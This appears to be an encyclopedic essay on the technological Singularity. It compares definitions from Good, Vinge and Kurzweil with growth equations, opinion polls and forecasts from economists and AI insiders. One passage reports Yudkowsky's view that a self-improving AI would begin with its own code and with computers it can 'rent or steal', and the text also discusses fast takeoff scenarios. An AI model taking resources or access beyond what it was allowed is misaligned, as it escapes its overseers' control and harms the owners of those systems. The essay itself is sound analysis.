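# Popular expectations of the technological Singularity and what quantitative growth models say

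## What "the Singularity" means and how growth curves differ

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), drives change so fast that ordinary forecasting fails. The idea took shape in the 1950s and 1960s, when a few mathematicians began to ask what would happen once machines could design better machines. Science-fiction writers and futurists spread it, and it now has believers inside AI companies and critics in economics departments. People who expect a Singularity usually imagine that change will accelerate suddenly and enormously. Few of them based that expectation on a growth model, a set of equations linking inputs such as labour, capital and ideas to output over time. Economists and AI researchers have built such models, some of which produce explosive growth and others only a modest rise in growth, depending on a handful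 of assumptions. Comparing the popular expectation with these models first requires specifying which Singularity is meant, because the word has several meanings and evidence for one may not support another.

### Senses of the word

The word goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute to him, the physicist and mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled their conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) quotes the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but adds that von Neumann seems to have had normal technical progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds.

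In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that the first such machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Good (1962) had already sketched this process, in which people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educate it, teach it how it was built, and then ask it for a larger and more economical model. Good's 1965 definition concerns machine intelligence and does not specify a rate of economic growth.

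The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the word "Singularity" famous, first through his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, according to the philosopher Max More in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a dialogue with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Vinge set out the argument in a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium. He described the Singularity as the point at which "our models must be discarded" because of greater-than-human intelligence, whether in a computer, a network, a person closely joined to a computer, or a biologically improved brain. He expected it between 2005 and 2030. Fast growth alone would not qualify, even at 30% a year, if humans still directed the economy. Vinge thought that without superhuman minds, accelerating technology would produce a glut of riches that nobody could properly absorb. A superhuman mind would meet his definition even if measured output stood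 still.

Kurzweil uses the word more broadly. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that human life changes irreversibly. In this account, the cause is a "law of accelerating returns", also the title of a 2001 essay by Kurzweil, under which evolution, first biological and then technological, keeps speeding itself up. Superhuman AI is one stage of this long acceleration, which culminates in people merging with their machines. Kurzweil states that growth rates will "still be finite" throughout, though growth will look vertical to anyone living through it.

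Economists took up the subject late and framed it in terms of economic output. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, examined the hypothesis that computing and AI will cross some boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply. An advantage of this version is that it can be tested against national statistics. A common threshold for "explosive growth" is world output growing by about 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate.

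In the strictest usage, that of mathematicians, a growing quantity has a singularity if it passes every finite level before some fixed date. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use this definition to sort looser uses of the term into two types. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every date; in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They place Kurzweil in the first group and Vinge, with some hesitation, in the second. The hesitation is fair, since Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, adopt the same two types and also consider less extreme outcomes that standard theory permits, such as a permanently higher but steady growth rate, or even a lower one.

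### Growth curves

One equation covers most of the curves in this debate:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is whatever is growing, such as a population, a stock of knowledge, or the capability of an AI system. The left side is the amount A gains per unit of time, and k sets the pace. The growth exponent p measures feedback, or how much a larger A helps produce more of itself. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1), and the different cases follow from this rate.

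When p = 0, there is no feedback and A gains the same amount every year, so growth is linear. When p = 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When p is between 0 and 1, the curve bends upwards but the percentage rate declines. When p is above 1, the percentage rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic.

Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year. If p = 1, it doubles every 35 years. If p = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.02t), which reaches 2 after 25 years. By then the growth rate has doubled to 4%, so the next doubling takes only 12.5 years and the one after that 6.25. The series 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … adds up to 50, so A doubles infinitely many times before year 50 and goes to infinity as that year approaches.

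| Year | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 8 |
| 49 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 100 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 595 | none |

For the first 25 years, the hyperbola and the exponential are hard to tell apart, especially with noisy data. Growth on the hyperbola doesn't pass 10% a year until year 40, or 30% until year 47. Several decades of steady single-digit growth are therefore weak evidence against a hyperbolic curve.

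Even when the exponent p is above 1, the date at which output becomes infinite can be far off. If the starting growth rate is g, that date is 1/((p − 1)g) years away. At 2% a year, this is 50 years for p = 2, a century for p = 1.5 and five centuries for p = 1.1. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their model of AI and the economy, where output can take many decades to diverge if the model is close to the threshold.

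The value p = 2 follows from a short argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If human researchers add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as it has in practice. Moravec then supposed that computers do the research, so that knowledge grows in proportion to their speed. Writing V for speed and W for knowledge, V = e^W and dW/dt = V, which together give dV/dt = V². Replacing human researchers with computers is enough to turn exponential growth into hyperbolic growth.

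The fourth curve in the table, double-exponential growth, does not correspond to any value of p. Its percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially, starting at 2% and rising by 2% a year in the table. The curve comes from the equation dA/dt = kA log A. Its doubling times also shrink (about 26 years, then 17, 13 and 10), but too slowly to add up to a finite date, so it never reaches infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), suggests that this growth could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number. According to Ord, Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the Singularity, favoured this curve over one with a mathematical singularity, partly because a finite world seemed unable to yield infinite knowledge.

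People often call any steep curve "exponential", which causes confusion. An exponential curve grows at a constant percentage rate, so it has no "knee", Kurzweil's term for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and then explosive. Where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. An exponential can still cross a threshold abruptly. In Kurzweil's parable, lily pads that keep doubling go from under 1% of a lake to all of it in seven doublings, which is surprising because the lake's size is fixed. Someone who expects the percentage growth rate itself to rise needs a double exponential or a hyperbola, and has to give a reason for the extra feedback.

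One can take a hyperbolic model seriously without believing that growth will reach infinity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite quantity at a finite date. Modellers treat that date as a limit by which the equation must have stopped applying, much as physicists treat a singularity in a theory as a sign that the theory omits some process. Exponential models also stop applying eventually. A population in a new habitat grows exponentially until crowding, negligible at first, dominates and the curve flattens into an S. A hyperbola could likewise describe AI progress well for only a few years, yet cover a vast range of capability in that time. How high the curve climbs before something else takes over is an empirical question that can't be settled from the equation.

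The shape of A's growth curve also depends on how A is measured, so a claim that "AI capability" is growing exponentially or hyperbolically means little without a stated scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so, as Ord points out, the same record is exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time a system works between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, but its reliability is then simply 100%.

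### Rates, levels and GDP

The usual measure of an economy is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year. "Real" GDP removes the effect of inflation, and dividing it by population gives a rough figure for average income. Because GDP counts things at their prices, it leaves out unpaid care of a child or a parent, and it counts a free online service mostly through the advertising that pays for it. Prices also affect how much each product matters for growth. When a product becomes very cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their money on it, and further improvements in it then add little to GDP growth.

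Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of about 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. Aghion and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that machine speed had increased by a factor of about a hundred billion since the Second World War, but that economic growth had not accelerated and might even be declining.

Growth rates are also hard to judge by feel, because small differences compound. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the annual growth rate this implies. At 2% a year, income is about a third higher after 15 years. At 4.7% it doubles, which most people would call a transformation. At 16.6% it rises tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. At 30%, which counts as explosive growth, income doubles in under three years and rises about 50-fold in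 15.

These figures assume the higher rate starts immediately. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 requires about 6% annual growth over the remaining ten. A forecast of 10% or 20% growth "by the 2030s" implies very different income levels from a forecast of 5%, even though it can sound only somewhat stronger.

### Three separate claims

Popular accounts of the Singularity tend to treat three claims as one: that AI becomes very capable, that AI research speeds itself up, and that the economy grows at rates never seen before. Davidson and colleagues describe how one might lead to the next. AI companies use their models to develop better models, which may set off an intelligence explosion. If firms then deploy the resulting abundance of intelligence throughout the economy, output may rise greatly. Each step is conditional, and it is easy to construct cases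 in which one happens without the next.

In the first scenario, AI systems match the best human researchers at every task, and a laboratory hands all its work over to them. Research runs ten times faster from that day. But good ideas keep getting harder to find, and better AI only partly makes up for it, so p = 1/2. Each doubling of capability then raises the yearly gain by only 41%, and the percentage growth rate falls by nearly 30%. Even with such capable AI, no intelligence explosion follows the initial jump. Life could still be turbulent. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up alone would pack a decade of human-paced progress into each year, with many of the same dangers as an intelligence explosion.

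Suppose an intelligence explosion makes cognitive work almost free in an economy that used to split its labour and capital equally between cognitive tasks, such as design, accounting and diagnosis, and physical ones, such as building, nursing and haulage. Suppose also that every product needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions. If the people and equipment freed from cognitive tasks move to physical ones and are just as productive there, output doubles. It then gets no further boost, because extra designs don't lead to more houses without more building work. Spread over 15 years, the doubling would add 4.7% a year to ordinary growth, which would be an extraordinary boom but still far below 30%.

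The fixed proportions are a simplification, but the structure comes from a model by Aghion and his co-authors in which cognitive productivity becomes infinite at a finite date. If production cannot do without physical tasks, this may have only a modest direct effect on output. But output still explodes if superhuman AI also finds ways to raise physical productivity without limit.

The third claim can also fail because of how GDP is measured. If self-improving AI gave every household an excellent doctor, tutor and lawyer at a price close to zero, people would live longer and know more, but they would spend less on these services. Moll and Imas warn that GDP may not fully capture such gains. A forecast of 30% GDP growth could therefore be wrong even though a forecast that life would be transformed was right.

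Aghion and his co-authors also show that output growth can accelerate without limit even without self-improving AI, so the claims do not build on one another in a strict order. This can happen if machines take over every task in the production of goods and technology keeps improving at its usual rate. Capital then no longer needs scarce workers to be useful, and each improvement in technology raises the rate at which machines can produce more machines.

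People have long held one of these claims while denying another. Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and economist, wrote in 1965 that within his own time computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet he expected no great acceleration in productivity. Moll and Imas now similarly think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for growth over the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10%. Nordhaus thought Simon's position was unstable because productivity would probably accelerate a great deal if computers really could duplicate humans. Much of the dispute between believers and economists is over how literally to take "anything" and how long there will still be tasks that machines cannot do.

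## What the public, AI insiders, economists and forecasters expect

Pollsters seldom ask about the Singularity by name. They ask whether machines will surpass people, how soon, and how that would affect jobs, safety and the economy. Many Americans expect superhuman AI within a few years. Fewer expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within months or less. When asked to estimate future economic growth, both the public and economists typically give a number close to today's rate.

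### Public polls on superhuman AI

The most direct evidence on takeoff comes from a poll by the consultancy Bryson Gillette, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that argues for strict limits on advanced AI. The poll surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with answers weighted to match the national population and a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defined "expert-level AI" for respondents as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish or treating patients as well as a specialist. It defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, including the design of better AI.

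*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 49% of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five. The question was "When do you think the following will be developed?", with choices from "already exists" to "never". On a separate question, 75% thought someone would develop expert-level AI and 67% thought someone would develop superhuman AI, while most of the rest thought something would prevent it. These results support the premise that many people believe AI will become very capable.

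About a third of respondents to Bryson Gillette's poll appear to consider a fast takeoff very likely, rating its likelihood above 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Respondents had read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI "potentially within months or even weeks", because the systems could speed up their own improvement. The share giving a rating above 80 appears to have been 42% among those who knew the most about current AI, 31% in the large middle group and 20% among those who knew the least. Bryson Gillette's conclusion that "few" Americans think expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI is therefore probably too strong. About half of respondents gave a rating above 80 to the likelihood of significant harm from AI without proper safeguards.

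The answers on timing also suggest something slower than a fast takeoff. The median expected date for superhuman AI was roughly three years after the median for expert-level AI, though that would still be extraordinarily quick. People may not hold these views firmly, since only about half the sample said they had thought with any frequency about AI's long-term effects. Many of the others were probably forming an opinion on the spot, just after reading about what researchers believe.

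Americans also gave early dates in an older survey. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (roughly, machines that can do most human work) by 2026, well before the dates AI experts gave at the time. Respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering chose somewhat later dates than the rest.

Polls from 2026 have asked more about fear and approval than about how fast AI will advance. At the end of September, Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about "superintelligent AI", described as AI that outdoes people in almost every field, from science to strategy and persuasion. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of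 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, in the same month, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can worry about an outcome they consider unlikely, so the 73% may include people who don't expect a Singularity. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it.

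Small changes in wording also greatly affect the answers. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* found that the share of Americans who consider AI better than humans at "thinking" was four points larger than the share who consider it worse. When Gallup asked in 2026 about particular tasks, including driving a car and giving medical advice, Americans rated AI below people on every task that Gallup had also asked about in 2023.

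These polls show little sign that the public expects an economic boom. When an Economist/YouGov poll in February 2026 asked about AI's effect on the US economy, 45% of respondents answered negative, 17% positive and 24% equally both (Draeger, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). Most respondents to the same poll expected AI to reduce the availability of jobs (YouGov, 2026). Some may have been thinking of jobs when they answered about the economy, and output can soar while employment falls. The question also asked only whether the effect was good or bad, so the answers don't show what growth rate people expect.

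### Growth forecasts from five groups

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, is the best source of numerical forecasts. It reports forecasts for the US economy, collected between October 2025 and February 2026, from 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate) and 401 members of the public. The paper mostly combines the industry and policy groups as 52 "AI experts".

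Participants considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days, autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
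- **Rapid.** AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous researchers compress years of work into months or days, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI systems can do, not how widely they are used, and an ability counts only if an AI system is as cheap and reliable at it as a human. Participants judged how likely each scenario was, then forecast growth both with everything taken into account and under each scenario. In the table, 2030 means average annual growth over 2025–2029, and 2050 means the same for 2045–2049. The growth figures are medians, and the second column shows averages.

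| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid AI | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Growth if rapid, 2030 | Growth if rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

US growth averaged 2.4% a year over 2021–2025, so the public's forecast for 2030 amounts to no change. Its forecast for 2050 is only slightly higher. In the rapid-AI scenario, the public's median rises to 4.5% by 2050, which is higher than the economists' and superforecasters' medians but lower than the AI experts'. Even in this scenario, where machines outperform people at most things, no group's median is close to the 30% that counts as explosive growth.

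An extra percentage point of annual growth still matters over a generation. Karger and colleagues calculate that US GDP would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 under the economists' rapid forecast, a quarter more than the $43.7 trillion implied by their overall forecast. The United States has grown that fast before, averaging about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, though its population was growing faster then. The economists are also more optimistic than most other forecasters. Their forecast of 2.5% growth for the late 2020s is higher than eight of the nine government, institutional and private forecasts the paper uses for comparison.

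The medians don't show how uncertain participants were, especially about the rapid scenario. For growth in 2050 under that scenario, the typical economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7%, and the typical AI expert gave 2.3% to 9.3%. The AI experts' pooled forecasts imply roughly a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach 10% or more. Some participants therefore take a growth explosion seriously, though few make it their central forecast.

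Economists most often explained the modest forecasts by pointing to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Participants with the highest growth forecasts expected AI-driven scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every obstacle, according to a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a relevant measure in such a world, or that the United States would still exist.

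In a related project, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. They found a similar gap between experts and AI companies, with the vast majority of forecasts falling far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. LEAP also offers a rough check on whether growth forecasts follow beliefs about AI. In February 2026, its members considered the same scenarios as Karger and colleagues' participants. They gave rapid progress a higher chance, but their economic forecasts were little different.

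Economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average, the public 18% and superforecasters 13%. Respondents were asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match to reality in 2030, so their answers depend on how they expected the experts to judge as well as on their own beliefs about AI. LEAP had earlier presented a comparable figure of 23% as an ordinary probability. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), critics objected that LEAP's members had predicted what share of panellists would choose the rapid scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute changed its wording.

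The sample has larger problems. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, of whom 147 (3%) completed the survey, and further screening left 121. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less widely published than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Reweighting the economists by experience and region barely changed the results. The researchers did not reweight the other groups, so the 27 industry professionals cannot be taken as representative of AI companies as a whole. The public sample came from an online panel, and its growth medians are based on 261 of the 401 respondents. Everyone saw charts of past growth while forecasting, which the researchers acknowledge may have pulled answers towards historical rates. The survey also closed in February 2026, before most of that year's advances in AI.

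### What AI insiders predict

AI insiders, people who work at AI companies or closely with them, have published much higher growth figures than Karger and colleagues' participants gave. Moll and Imas list several. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach "30%/year and beyond" in the decade ahead. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the remark.

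Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean a doubling every year, which is 100% growth. But the phrase doesn't specify an interval, and three doublings over the decade would need only about 23% growth a year. Most of these statements are also vague about probability, since "could" is compatible with a 60% chance or a 5% chance. Participants in Karger and colleagues' survey, however, had to give a figure that they thought growth was equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Part of the gap between these statements and the survey forecasts may come from comparing vivid possibilities with median estimates.

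Insiders also make predictions about work, usually with shorter deadlines. Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forecast in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that whole classes of jobs would disappear while the world grew richer at an unprecedented pace. For comparison, economists in Karger and colleagues' study forecast US unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid.

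The economist Tom Cunningham's conference notes, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025), report that most economists expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth over the decade to 2035, while most AI insiders expect it to add between 3 and 30. With ordinary growth of 2%, total growth would be about 2.1–3.5% a year in the economists' range and about 5–32% in the insiders'. A longer table of published estimates in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) shows a similar divide among formal studies, with ten of the fourteen estimating a gain of 1.5 points or less and two estimating 18 or more.

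The most important difference between the studies in that table is the kind of AI they assume. Many of the low estimates are based on how much work roughly current AI could do profitably. The investment bank Goldman Sachs, which arrived at 1.5 points, left out physical and outdoor work and capped the difficulty of the tasks that AI could handle. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, at 0.15 points, assumed that firms would eventually automate only 23% of the tasks exposed to AI, and it did not count new products. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points takes the same approach. Among the high estimates, a simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reaches 18 points by assuming that AI automates all work within 20 years. The research group Epoch's GATE model reaches 30, although its lead author does not expect such growth in the United States within a decade.

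Korinek also co-authored a much lower estimate in the table, with Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson. They assumed that generative AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and arrived at 2.8 points. Korinek's estimates of 2.8 and 18 differ because they assume different AI capabilities, not because Korinek changed position on the economics. The range of forecasts has remained wide since Cunningham compiled the table. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found published forecasts of added growth from 0.1% to 30% a year.

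### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, most academic forecasts are low because they assume no further growth in capabilities, and economists' forecasts would be much higher if they expected the same capabilities as insiders. Karger and colleagues tested this and reached the opposite conclusion, at least for the people they surveyed.

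Their method treats a growth forecast as the outcome of a lottery. First draw a scenario, then draw a forecaster, then draw a growth rate from the range that this forecaster considers possible in that scenario. Repeating the lottery many times gives a spread of growth rates, measured by their variance, and a standard rule of statistics divides it in two:

total variance = average variance within a scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

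Each part divides further into each forecaster's stated uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. The shares for the economists' GDP growth forecasts are below, with those for 2050 in brackets.

| | A forecaster's own uncertainty | Disagreement between forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Within a scenario | 78.7% (75.3%) | 16.1% (19.4%) |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% (5.0%) | 0.3% (0.3%) |

Most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what growth will be, whatever AI can do. Nearly all the disagreement in the right-hand column is about growth within a given scenario rather than about which scenario will come true. Karger and colleagues report the same pattern for their other groups and for outcomes such as employment and inequality.

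Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The 0.3% is small despite this disagreement because economists expect the scenario to have little effect on growth. The published shares imply that average growth is only about one percentage point higher under rapid AI than under the other two scenarios combined. Raising the chance of rapid AI from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds only 0.13 points to expected growth. If economists thought that rapid AI would add ten points, the same increase would add 1.3 points, more than the gap between the lower and upper quartiles of their overall forecasts for 2030.

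So the result depends on what people in the sample already believe about economics. Opinions about AI progress can't produce large differences in growth forecasts among people who think very capable AI would raise growth only a little, but they matter a great deal among those who think it would raise growth enormously, as many insiders do. Cunningham compared economists with insiders, whereas Karger and colleagues mostly measured differences within a group of economists.

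Advanced AI also means different things in the two accounts. Many of the studies in Cunningham's table cover tools much like those available when they were written, so better AI would raise their estimates. The rapid scenario describes far more capable systems, which outperform people at most tasks by 2030, but nothing beyond that. Someone who forecasts 30% growth may be imagining vast numbers of such systems, still improving after 2030. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even their most extreme scenario may not capture what these people expect, and that two participants could imagine different machines when they picture "rapid" progress. Some of the disagreement that they attribute to economics could therefore be disagreement about AI.

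The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, to keep a few outliers from dominating the variance. The cap doesn't affect the medians, but some experts had forecast growth well above it, and the pooled results treat a forecast of 30% the same as one of 10%. This removes most of the range in dispute between people who expect 3% growth and people who expect 30%. Another weakness is that the researchers had to exclude 11–21% of the economists' forecasts from the calculation, depending on the question, because they were mathematically inconsistent.

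Yet Cunningham's explanation can't be the whole story either, because economists' and AI experts' forecasts move further apart when both groups are asked to assume the same AI progress. If they differed only in how much progress they expected, their forecasts should converge. The gap between their median growth forecasts for 2050 is half a percentage point overall and 1.8 points under the rapid AI scenario. Going by their own answers, economists who became certain of the rapid scenario would raise their median forecast for 2050 only from 2.5% to 3.5%, far below Amodei's 10–15%. To reach his figure, they would have to expect AI well beyond that scenario or change their minds about how an economy responds to AI.

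### Dramatic beliefs and ordinary growth

The same population, and even the same person, can thus have striking expectations of AI and unremarkable forecasts of economic growth. The members of the public who gave a 59% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress also gave a median growth forecast of 2.4% for 2030. Doubt about the technology can't fully explain this, because their forecasts remained moderate when they were asked to assume rapid progress. National polls of different samples show an equally sharp contrast. About half of Americans expected superhuman AI within five years, but only 17% thought that AI's effect on the economy would be positive.

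The two beliefs do not necessarily contradict each other. Many of the economists had reasons for holding both, such as slow adoption and shortages of energy and chips. Others may have had no view about how AI affects GDP and stayed near the historical line on the chart. The medians do not show whether a forecast of 2.4% was considered or a default. Because growth compounds, a person who forecast 4.5%, the public's rapid forecast for 2050, may well have been picturing a transformed world.

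Beliefs about capability and growth go together most clearly among AI insiders who speak in public, but it is uncertain whether their colleagues share those beliefs. The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey, about half of them from industry, gave a median growth forecast of 5.3% for 2050 under rapid progress. This was higher than any other group's but about half the low end of Amodei's range. Perhaps the insiders with the boldest views publish them while the rest stay quiet, or perhaps the boldest did not answer an economists' questionnaire. The survey had 27 industry respondents, too few to tell which explanation is right.

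## The case for a Singularity that rests on no growth model

The best-known arguments for a Singularity, from Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, are about minds and the machines that might run them, and none starts from an equation for economic output. Each depends on at least one step whose size or speed nobody has measured.

### A machine that designs machines

Good's argument needs only two premises: that people will build an ultraintelligent machine, and that designing machines is one of the activities at which it surpasses them. Since people designed the first such machine, it can design a better one, and its successors can do the same.

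Good (1959) gave an earlier, even shorter version in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that once a machine is good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" will "clearly occur", machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer need to work. Neither version gives a rate. Ord points out that Good left even the repetition of the design step implicit.

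The reasoning is hard to fault, but it leaves open how much better each machine is than its designer. If every machine is 10% better, the machine after a hundred rounds is nearly 14,000 times better than the first. If the improvement instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every machine still designs a better one, as Good described, but none is ever more than 22% better than the first. To get an explosion, Good needs something like what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the "proportionality thesis", that a given increase in intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

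The time each round takes matters just as much. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes, because a small share of them emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If the reaction had reached the same ratio without needing those late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

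For AI, the equivalent delay is the time needed to turn a better idea into a better system. Rewriting software may take hours, while building a chip factory takes years. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving AI to begin with its own code and with computers it can rent or steal. A gain of 0.1% an hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than an investment that returns 100-fold once a year. This is why believers in a fast takeoff don't worry much about slow factories. But the calculation assumes that gains of 0.1% an hour are available and would continue for a year.

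### Minds that people cannot predict

Vinge argued that animals adapt to new problems little faster than natural selection allows, whereas people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out ideas in their heads. He reasoned that machines able to run such trials faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. These machines would also build even more intelligent ones, on a shorter timescale. Because people cannot think like these machines, they could not predict what the machines would do, and human models of the future would stop working.

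Vinge based the timing of the Singularity on hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge wrote that if they were right, the Singularity might never happen. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and the world would have very powerful computers that never "wake up".

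The premise about unpredictability is not quantitative, and it has limits. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its individual moves. As Yudkowsky notes, anyone who could would play at least as well as Deep Blue. But they could predict that it would win. Some of a superior mind's results may be predictable even when its methods are not, and economic growth is a result. Vinge's argument therefore doesn't rule out forecasting growth. It doesn't favour a high forecast either, because discarding every model would also mean discarding any that predicts 30% growth.

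Vinge also distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than a human one from a mind that is qualitatively better. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation concerned faster minds, though better ones mattered more. Speed can be measured, but nobody has a scale for how far a "strongly superhuman" mind would exceed a person, and Vinge conceded that he had only analogies for what would follow.

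### The falling price of computing

Kurzweil's argument contains far more numbers. In outline, Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, reasoned as follows:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles at ever shorter intervals.
2. Imitating the working of a human brain takes a finite amount of computing, about 10^16 calculations per second.
3. Brain scanning is improving exponentially too, and will reveal the brain's methods, so that suitable software exists by the mid-2020s.
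4. Machines with human abilities will also have perfect recall and much faster signals. They will copy skills from one another and redesign themselves, so they will soon leave unaided humans far behind.

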